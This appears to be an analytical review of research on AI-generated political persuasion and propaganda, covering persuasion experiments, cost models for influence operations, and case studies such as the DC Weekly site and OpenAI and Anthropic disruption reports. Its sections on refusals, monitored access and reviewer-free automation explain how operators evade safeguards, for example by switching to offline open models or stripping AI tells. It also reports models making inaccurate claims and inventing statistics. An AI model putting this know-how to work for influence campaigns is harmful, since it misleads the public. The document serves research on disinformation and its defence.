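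The analysis also has weaknesses that matter under either reading. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned it before collecting the data, and a search through several features is more likely to turn up a chance pattern than a test of one prediction is. They did not assign task completion at random, so something else that improves with model size could be responsible. Size and task completion also rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers advise readers to treat the conclusion as tentative. A cleaner experiment would degrade the grammar or coherence of good messages in steps and show the different versions to randomly chosen readers.

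The result is still good evidence that short political messages need a minimum level of fluency to persuade. Legibility and staying on topic are basic parts of fluency, and text without them has little chance of persuading anyone. The result is weaker evidence that more polish makes no difference, because adequate and excellent messages can both get the top score of 3.

### What persuades once the writing is good

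Larger models kept some advantage in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a set position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. They were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

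The researchers measured scale by the amount of computation used in training, which depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points. Among open models that had all received the same further training, it added 1.83 points. The table compares this gain with those from other changes.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 points |
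| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.43 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the training that follows next-word prediction. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.19 points that the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among models post-trained by their own developers, scale made no reliable difference. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was also no more persuasive than an open model with 8 billion parameters when a second model chose the best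 of at least 12 possible replies for the small model at each turn. This selection raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9.

The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and these gains had little to do with smoother prose. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, and across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to appeal to a person's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

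More claims also meant more false ones. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or about 6.6 inaccurate claims. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, 16.0% of them inaccurate, or about 0.9 inaccurate claims.

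The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information led it to make slightly more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. However, someone who wants to spread one particular falsehood needs people to believe only that claim, not the others around it.

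*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to studies up to October 2025, describes an experiment in which Timm and colleagues had AI agents invent plausible statistics in personalised debates. The agents shifted opinions more than ordinary human arguments did. Because the comparison was with people's arguments, the experiment does not show that invented statistics work better than real ones from the same model.

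Hackenburg and colleagues collected their last conversations in May 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Because post-training mattered more than scale among the leading models, the figure of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in scale is a poor basis for estimating how persuasive the models of late 2026 are. The participants were also paid, and other people may not choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot.

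### Propaganda and false claims

The policy positions in these experiments were matters of opinion. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested specific claims from real propaganda, several of them false or debatable. The claims came from six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably linked to the governments of Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, and another that the United States had faked reports of chemical attacks in Syria.

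The researchers gave the largest GPT-3 model a sentence or two stating each article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each of the six topics. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with the main points, some after reading an article on the topic and others without reading one.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
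|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the claim, 16 of 18 | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article per topic, better-written prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the originals. After one person read the 18 articles and dropped two that never made the intended claim, the remaining 16 were not significantly less persuasive than the originals. Rewriting the prompts in better English had a similar effect.

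The two discarded articles fit the findings on task completion. Removing them raised the average by 2.1 points, so they must have scored about 19 points lower than the other articles on the same topics. GPT-3's average effect was 19.1 points, which means the two failures persuaded hardly anyone. The other 16 were about as persuasive as propaganda written by people, so an operator who can spot the failures loses little by using a model that sometimes produces them.

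The 52.7% in the last row is probably too high, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best articles. Some of those articles scored well only because of who happened to read them. A propagandist would have to choose articles before seeing any results.

All these effects are much larger than any Kreps and colleagues found. This may be partly because few Americans had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for the wall, while most had one on the wall itself. Goldstein and colleagues also asked people about the exact claim immediately after they read it. Their agreement may fade, and people outside a survey may also see opposing claims. Some readers agreed without trusting the text, as 47.4% agreed with the original propaganda's main point although only 38.7% found the propaganda trustworthy.

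Experiments with shorter texts found smaller differences between human and machine writing. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets, some by GPT-3 and some by real Twitter users, and asked whether each was true. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that participants correctly judged 92% of the false tweets by people and 89% of those by GPT-3. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only three more mistakes per hundred false tweets. Participants were also better at recognising true tweets when GPT-3 had written them. They therefore believed GPT-3 more whether the tweets were true or false, which may have been because its tweets were easier to understand.

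In an experiment reported in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) found that whether a person or an AI had written a headline made little difference to how accurate people thought it was or how willing they were to share it. They surveyed people in 27 European countries about eight short headlines on the war between Russia and Ukraine. People had written four of the headlines and AI the other four, and half of each set were false. Respondents rated the false headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them. Their trust in institutions and the media, their ideology and their tendency to think a problem through also affected their answers.

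Headlines are too short to show much difference in writing quality, and GPT-2 could already write ones that readers could not tell from real ones, so a more capable model has little room to improve their fluency. The 27-country result therefore suggests that machine-written headlines are now as believable as human-written ones, but it is not evidence that longer or more elaborate falsehoods have stopped improving.

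### When readers know that a machine wrote the text

In most of these experiments, readers did not know who had written the text. If they would reject a message they knew a machine had written, an operator would need text that passes as human. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

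The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. This held across political parties, ages, and levels of education and experience with AI.

A small effect of labelling could have gone undetected. With about 530 people in each group, and assuming a standard deviation of 20 points in individual opinion change, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups would be about 2.4 points. Labels might have reduced persuasion by a point or two, but they clearly did not remove most of it. Other experiments have found some reduction. For example, Noels and colleagues cite work by Teigen and colleagues in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

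Text can therefore persuade readers without passing as human. A regular ChatGPT user who recognises a chat model's style in a post may still accept the post's argument. However, the label in this experiment described the author as an expert and gave no reason to suspect a hidden motive. Readers might react very differently to a label saying that a foreign government had ordered the message.

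## How reliable a generator must be before it saves money

Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-3's propaganda articles were about as persuasive as the originals once they dropped two of the 18. Someone had to read all 18 to find those two, and an operator has to pay for that reading. If a model fails often enough, paying a worker to check its drafts costs more than paying the same worker to write the articles.

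### The cost of a usable post

Musser compares the two methods by what one post costs. A worker who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour produces them at w/L each. With a model, the worker requests and checks drafts α times as fast as writing, so each check costs w/(αL). Generating the draft adds a computing cost, IC. Only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, perhaps after a light edit, so the operator pays for 1/*p* drafts on average to get one post:

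cost of a usable machine-written post = (w/(αL) + IC) / *p*

The model saves money when this is less than w/L. The two methods cost the same when

*p* = 1/α + IC × L/w

The simpler rule that α × *p* must exceed 1 leaves out the last term, which is small when computing costs much less than wages.

Musser's average estimates are $0.44 for a human-written post and about $0.01 for generating a draft. If α is 5, checking a draft costs 8.8 cents, which brings the total to 9.8 cents per draft. The model then breaks even with human writing when about 22% (9.8/44) of its drafts are usable.

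| Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.98 | 123% more |
| 20% | $0.49 | 11% more |
| 25% | $0.39 | 11% less |
| 50% | $0.20 | 55% less |
| 75% | $0.13 | 70% less |
| 100% | $0.10 | 78% less |

The cheaper method changes when the usable-output rate passes 22%, though the rate itself can rise smoothly through that point. Most of the savings come soon after. Raising the rate from 25% to 50% saves about 20 cents a post, while raising it from 50% to 100% saves only another 10. Even with a perfect model, the operator pays a person to read every draft.

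### Where the estimates come from

Influence operations do not publish their accounts, so Musser estimated a range for each quantity.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage (w) | $1.41 to $9.53 an hour | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations |
| Posts written per hour (L) | 5 to 25 | Work quotas in press reports |
| Checking speed (α) | 2 to 10 times writing speed | Studies of programmers using AI assistants |
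| Generation cost (IC) | $0.0006 to $0.024 a draft | 2023 prices for about 40 tokens, with an allowance for operators who run their own model |

Musser then calculated the results for 10,000 random combinations of these values. The average break-even rate was 25%, with 95% of results between 12% and 51%. Generating the drafts accounts for less than a fifth of that average, and checking them for the rest. A model that produced usable drafts 75% of the time would save about $3 million over ten million posts, or roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them, though the estimates ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Savings reached about 70% for a highly reliable model.

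Nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even rate comes from α, which no study had measured for propagandists. In one of the programming studies, people worked about 6% faster with an assistant while accepting 25% of its suggestions, which implies an α of a little over 4. Another study implies an α of 9 or more. These figures may not carry over to tweets, which are easier to judge than code but also take less time to write. At 25 posts an hour, a worker spends 2.4 minutes on each, so an α of 5 means requesting, reading and judging a draft in 29 seconds.

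The average of $0.44 also combines two very different kinds of operation. The highest wages come from advertisements by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election. It expected its staff to write only five or six tweets an hour, so each tweet cost between 46 cents and $1.91. The lowest wages come from Cyber Front Z, a Russian group that offered a reporter from the news site *Fontanka* a job in 2022. The group wanted 200 comments a shift, at 6 to 14 cents each. Musser drew wages and quotas independently, which mixes the two operations and gives an average that fits neither.

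### Cheaper generation

Computing prices have fallen since Musser's estimates. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* compares the cost of ten news articles a day for a month. A Chinese content company would charge about $4,500 for the 300 articles, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro would write them for $0.30. At that price per token, a 40-token post costs about $0.00004. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, assumes that fluent, tailored text is now inexpensive at scale.

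In the worked example, the lower price moves the break-even rate from 22.3% to 20.0%. Even if generation were free, the rate could not fall below 20% while α is 5, because checking a draft takes a fifth as long as writing a post. At the same price per token, a 2026 model that reasons for 1,000 tokens before each post would raise the rate only to 20.3%.

The cost of generating text matters more where labour is very cheap. If a comment costs 6 cents to write by hand, the break-even rate is 37% when drafts cost one cent each and 20% when they are nearly free.

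The $0.30 for 300 articles also leaves out the cost of checking them. If an editor charges a fifth of the writing price to check each draft, and 89% are usable (as 16 of GPT-3's 18 were), the month's articles cost about $1,000, almost all of it for the editor's wages. That is still far below the $4,500 for human writing.

### Operators and languages

Wages have little effect on the break-even rate because the same worker, at the same wage, would do either the writing or the checking. In the worked example, doubling the wage lowers the rate only from 22.3% to 21.1%, although it roughly doubles the savings in dollars.

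How a team works matters more. Suppose one reviewer only accepts or rejects drafts, gets through them eight times as fast as a writer could write them, and keeps 20%. That reviewer produces 1.6 times as many posts as the writer would. Another reviewer, using the same model, rewrites prompts and fixes sentences. This one works only four times as fast as the writer but keeps 60% of the drafts, and so produces 2.4 times as many posts. Musser therefore warns against reading *p* as the share of drafts that are perfect on the first try.

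Models write better in languages that make up more of their training data, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out. They might reach the break-even rate in English years before they reach it in a language with little text online. An operator working in a foreign language may gain more from the same model, since most people read a second language faster than they write it, but may miss phrasing that a native speaker would find odd.

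Some organisations will keep using human writers after a model becomes cheaper. Musser contrasts private firms, which profit from cutting costs, with government departments, where a manager's standing may depend on having a large staff. Similarly, analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfake videos in the 2010s, but these remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed. Musser suggests that ease of use may affect adoption more than capability does.

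### What GPT-3 could do with an editor

Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova tested GPT-3 on six tasks that disinformation campaigns require. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the results in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021).

| Job | How GPT-3 did |
|---|---|
| Writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very well, with little human help |
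| Writing a medium-length story from a headline | Well, and consistently after further training |
| Rewriting a news article to fit a different viewpoint | Reasonably well with little oversight, in a small test |
| Inventing conspiracy narratives | Easily copied the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory; its effect on followers is unknown |
| Dividing groups by race or religion | Credible messages within minutes, with a human partner |
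| Changing people's views | Moved survey respondents, with humans choosing the messages |

In the test of whether messages could change people's views, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages. People had selected those messages from GPT-3's output, so the result is only weak evidence of how persuasive its average draft would be. Buchanan and colleagues did not report how many drafts they rejected or how long the selection took, both of which are needed to estimate *p* and α.

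What counts as "usable" also depends on the job. QAnon messages are vague and sometimes nonsensical, and the researchers, in a passage quoted by Vice, say GPT-3's output often fit that style best when the model had trouble staying consistent. A draft that an editor would reject as a news story could pass as a QAnon post, so the same model has a higher *p* for QAnon posts than for news stories.

Other studies give rough figures for *p*. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that GPT-3 satisfied 80 of 102 requests for false tweets in Spitale and colleagues' experiment. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, it satisfied 16 of 18 requests for propaganda articles. Those rates, 78% and 89%, are well above 51%, the top of Musser's range. Both groups required only that the text do the job, and a careful operator might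 reject more. But even if the operator rejected a third of the tweets that passed, GPT-3's success rate would still be above 50%. So by 2020, generating and reviewing short English text had probably become cheaper than writing it by hand.

GPT-2 is a closer case. OpenAI found about half its samples reasonable on familiar subjects, which would be enough at most values of α. But a reasonable sample may not argue for what the operator wants, and a base model offers little control over that. Instruction training helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training open models on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers was enough to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model about as persuasive as Meta's own, more extensively trained version.

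### Refusals and monitored access

Developers can lower *p* by training a model to refuse. In the worked example, a model that produces usable drafts 90% of the time would have to refuse about three-quarters of the requests it could otherwise satisfy before the savings disappeared. In the 2024 test of election disinformation, only three of 13 models openly refused more than 10% of the requests in any category.

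A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser uses λ for the chance that any one draft leads to detection and P for the cost of each detection. Opening a new account and starting again might take a worker half an hour to two hours, at an average cost of $6.84. Monitoring therefore adds an average of P × λ to the cost of every draft, including the unusable ones.

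Suppose 75% of drafts are usable. If monitoring catches one draft in 1,000, a usable post costs 14 cents instead of 13. If it catches one in 100, the cost rises to 22 cents, and at about one in 30, writing by hand costs the same. Musser's own estimate of this break-even rate is 4% of drafts, with a range from 0.9% to 12%.

This deterrent is much weaker if the operator can download another model, since nobody can monitor a model running on the operator's own computers. If the downloadable model produces 90% as many usable drafts as the monitored one, switching to it becomes cheaper once monitoring catches roughly one draft in 500. In that case, even the best monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. In 2023, Musser judged in a summary for CSET that the best models were mostly monitored but that many capable ones were open.

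Small open models have since become good enough for many of these jobs. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) ran four small models offline on ordinary computers. The models replied to archived Reddit debates as eight political characters, such as a sarcastic far-right one. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, and the replies fitted the characters about equally well whichever model wrote them.

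An operator has little reason to build a model from scratch. Musser considers an operator who can either adapt an open model to 85% reliability for $600 or build one that is 100% reliable for $4.6 million. The more expensive model pays off only after about 410 million posts.

### When nobody checks the drafts

Without a reviewer, a draft costs a cent or less instead of 9.8 cents, but the operator also publishes the bad drafts. How much these hurt the operator depends on what the operator has to lose. In 2023, for example, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which revealed that their text was machine-generated.

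Musser's equations do not put a price on such failures, but the calculation is easy to extend. Suppose that each bad post costs the operator h dollars and that a reviewer would catch them all. Checking costs 8.8 cents a draft, while not checking costs (1 − *p*) × h on average. Full automation is then cheaper when

*p* > 1 − 0.088/h

If a bad post costs the operator $1, at least 91% of drafts must be usable before posting without review saves money. If a bad post costs $10 because it exposes an established account, at least 99.1% must be usable. A model can therefore save money with a reviewer long before it is reliable enough to use without one. But if a bad post costs less than 8.8 cents, checking drafts is never worth the reviewer's wages. An operator who floods a discussion to distract people can lose almost that little from a bad post.

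Buchanan and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). Four years later, Olejnik wrote that people still approved the content, but argued that full automation was within reach because a second model could do the checking.

An imperfect machine reviewer can still make a generator's published output more reliable. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 drafts are usable, and that the reviewer passes all of these and rejects 90 of the 100 bad ones. The operator then publishes 910 posts, of which 10, or 1.1%, are bad. The review takes some extra computing, but it raises the share of usable posts from 90% to 98.9%.

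Olejnik's experiment shows that such a system can run, but not how reliable it is. One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, scored all the replies, including its own, and no person checked its scores. The replies were supposed to be about 300 characters long. When answering an original post, the models came within 20% of that length at most a quarter of the time, despite high scores for staying in character.

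Live conversation leaves little room for human review, since checking every reply would take much of the time the model is supposed to save. *Tailored Truths* (2025) compares the cost of an AI system that debates people with the earnings of trafficking victims forced to run online scams in Myanmar, about $2.13 an hour. By that comparison, the system would be 119 times as cost-effective. The figure leaves out the cost of a reviewer, so it applies only to operators who can tolerate whatever the model says.

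### Whether writing costs matter

Even a large percentage saving on writing may reduce a campaign's total cost only slightly. EleutherAI, which was building an open model similar to GPT-3, pointed out in *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) that troll farms were already cheap and easy to run. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They suggested that spammers likewise have more trouble finding the few people who will fall for a message than writing one.

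The IRA's finances give a rough upper limit on the savings. Press reports put its 2014 budget at $10 million, with half for cash payments, probably salaries. If every employee did nothing but write posts, a 70% saving on writing would cut the budget by 35%. Many of the 600 employees must have had other duties, so the real figure would be lower. Musser models only an established operation, which already has its fake accounts and is deciding how to write its next post.

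The objection is weaker for someone with no staff. In 2022 a researcher trained a public model on posts from the anonymous forum 4chan and then posted more than 30,000 of its messages there. Few people could write that many by hand. 4chan also lets people post without accounts, which removes the cost of obtaining them, one of the main costs that Musser leaves out.

Copied text challenges the cost comparison more directly. An operator who pastes one message into a thousand accounts, or uses software to swap a few words in each copy, pays almost nothing per post. A reviewed machine post at 10 cents costs more than that at any value of *p*. Musser replies that the estimate of w/L comes from real wages and quotas, so it already reflects any copying that staff did to meet those quotas. That answers the objection for Cyber Front Z's 200 comments a shift, but not for fully automated networks. Many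 of the Egyptian and Saudi posts that Twitter removed, for instance, were automated quotations from the Quran, and a language model would not have made those cheaper.

For these operators, a model's main advantage is that its posts differ from one another. Investigators often find campaigns through repeated text, which can expose longer writing as well as short posts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* describes the Inside Syria Media Center, a website that Russian military intelligence ran under the names of invented journalists. An editor at another publication began to investigate after discovering that the journalists were plagiarising each other.

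Falling computing prices matter most for unreviewed posts. At $0.00004 each, these posts can each have different wording and still cost almost as little as copies. Lower prices barely change the break-even rate for reviewed posts.

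## What happened when machine text was used to mislead

By 2023, language models could write short propaganda cheaply, and in experiments it persuaded readers about as well as human-written propaganda did. Outside experiments, this could have led to more misleading text, more people being misled, or changes in political outcomes such as election results. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, because an operator can publish ten times as many articles without gaining any readers.

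### A Russian site that switched to AI

The best before-and-after comparison comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

Until 20 September, the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From then on they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. They also had a model score source articles for importance, probably to help choose which to use. The researchers know this because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. One note identified the model as GPT-3, and another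 included a statement that the article favoured Donald Trump and the Republicans, as instructed.

| Measure | Copying | AI rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output (busier months before the switch = 1) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average mixture of topics in an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
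| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The site had published much less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. Something else, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time, and a study of one site cannot rule that out.

The last four rows show a classifier's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fits the description. They compare June with October, when war broke out between Israel and Hamas, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The topic mixture is weaker evidence that the site covered more subjects, because it measures how many topics each article combines. A site with one article on each of 28 separate topics would score zero.

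Wack and colleagues tested whether the articles had become less effective by showing 880 Americans stories about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main points, and the difference was not significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible either way, with a difference of roughly 0.05 on a five-point scale.

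People had written the copied articles, so the switch did not make the site's writing more fluent. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a campaign's writing improves. The operators also saved little on writing, since copying already cost almost nothing. The model let them translate stories, add a cynical slant to ordinary news reports and avoid duplicate text that investigators could search for.

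DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. It was one of more than a dozen stories that the operators carefully invented. The site's routine AI-written articles probably served mainly to make it look real.

### Counting machine-written falsehoods

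Other counts also show an increase in machine-written material. Hans Hanley and Zakir Durumeric of Stanford University ran detection software on more than 15 million articles from about 3,000 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share the software classed as machine-written grew by more than half on mainstream sites and more than fivefold on misinformation sites. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, counted 49 sites made up largely of AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. Some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search, and many of these sites exist to earn advertising money.

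Hanley and Durumeric found that machine-generated articles increased markedly on small sites and misinformation sites after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with no comparable increase on large mainstream sites. GPT-3 had already written news articles in 2020 that readers could hardly distinguish from real ones. The increase therefore came more than two years after machine-generated text became convincing, when a free chat model that followed instructions made it easy for anyone to produce.

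Most of the AI-generated misinformation that people have identified on social media is visual. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 posts on X that had received a Community Note, a correction that users write and other users rate as helpful. A language model read the notes and classed about 5% of the posts as AI-generated. Of these, 56% contained an image and 37% a video, and most of the rest linked to AI-generated content elsewhere or reposted it. Machine-written text hardly appears in these figures, but it may be undercounted, because a note only has to explain why a post is false, and readers can't tell from a fluent sentence whether a machine wrote it.

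The 5% is also uncertain. Three assistants checked 400 of the posts and judged, on average, 75% of those in the AI group and 22% of those in the other group to be AI-generated. If those rates held for the whole collection, the AI share would be about 25%.

After adjusting for followers, media type and other differences, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-generated posts received about 10% more views and 34% more likes than other flagged posts. But the flagged posts averaged more than two million views each, so the study compares only falsehoods that had already reached large audiences and does not show how widely a typical AI-generated falsehood spreads.

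Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. Researchers judged that 46 could contribute to a specific harm, such as financial loss, damage to health or violent unrest, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. Full Fact did not select the items at random, so these proportions are weak evidence about AI misinformation in general. The researchers also assessed only potential harm and did not count people who were harmed.

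### What campaigns used the models for

AI companies can see what operators ask a model to do, which these counts miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The company followed it with *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers similar uses of Claude.

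Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale. A campaign scores 1 if it stays on one platform and attracts nobody outside its own accounts, 4 if mainstream media pick it up, 5 if celebrities amplify it, and 6 if it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

| Campaign | Main use of the model | Known audience | Rating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about US tariffs and technology | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 | OpenAI |
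| Kenyan posts praising a minister | Batches of 50 tweets | None found outside the network | 1 | Anthropic |
| Russian promotion of a fake think tank | Social media posts | Few views per post; most Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories | None found outside the channels that posted it | 3 | Anthropic |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; some regional news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |
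| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Long articles and posts | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; several news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |

The ratings depend more on where a campaign's content appeared than on how many people saw it. The Argentine and African campaigns scored 4 because real news sites published some of their articles, although their own Facebook pages attracted few people. Many of the African articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but found no credible evidence that he existed.

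The companies also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI describes a 3 as activity on several platforms with some sign of reaching real audiences, while Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi campaign a 3 without finding that it had reached a wider audience.

Good writing was useful to these operators, but some worried that it looked like AI. Two campaigns removed em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled. In the think tank campaign, operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the think tank's own website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

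The campaign that OpenAI rated highest relied on AI text less than most. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5, the first time it had disrupted a campaign at that level. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how they also used it to create fake leaked documents. But much of the center's published work appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

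### Same prompt, different audiences

One batch of tweets separates the effect of the text from the effect of the account that posts it. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

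Views therefore differed by a factor of about 2,600, followers by a factor of about 730, and views per follower by a factor of less than four. The tweets were not identical, and two accounts are a tiny sample, but it would be hard to attribute most of the gap in views to the writing.

Follower counts can also overstate an audience. In another campaign, an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014 under another name and then posted nothing for years. OpenAI suspected that the operators had taken over an old account, in which case the followers had never chosen to read its propaganda.

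### Careless work at scale

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine AI-assisted campaigns documented by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, and others. It likewise found that few real people engaged with the material. AI had helped the campaigns produce more content faster, but much of it was poor, with broken text, bad grammar and stiff synthetic presenters.

A network that Graphika called Falsos Amigos used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to recycle articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Its summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some of its images still carried the CGTN logo. CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, published nearly identical headlines on different sites and sometimes left its prompts in the articles.

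Most of these are editing failures that a more fluent model would not have prevented. The models of 2025 could write clean prose, but an operator who wants volume has little reason to pay someone to check it. The low quality of published text is therefore poor evidence that the models were not yet fluent enough to pose a risk.

Low engagement does not always mean a small audience, because many people watch videos without commenting. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 120 million views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it as a failure because some videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. If even a tenth of the views were real, people watched the videos 12 million times, though nobody knows whether they believed what they saw.

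### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted in 2023 that AI would make little difference to misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, an article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, they argued that neither a shortage of falsehoods nor their poor quality had been limiting misinformation.

Falsehoods were already plentiful, yet most people saw few of them. The small group who consumed many tended to look for them, often because they distrusted mainstream news, and adding more articles would not enlarge that group. Producers could also write convincing text and edit photographs without AI, and crude material did well enough with people who already agreed with it. AI would not make tailored messages much more effective either, since an operator still needs data about each person and a way to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues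 later found that tailoring added little to persuasion, which supports the point about tailored messages.

The argument depends on how posts reach users. Suppose that one post in 1,000 on a platform is misleading and that each user sees 200 posts a day. If the platform picked posts at random, a user would see one misleading post every five days, and doubling the supply of misleading posts would double the number each user sees. If users see only posts from accounts they follow, and the new misleading posts come from accounts that nobody follows, doubling the supply would barely change what users see.

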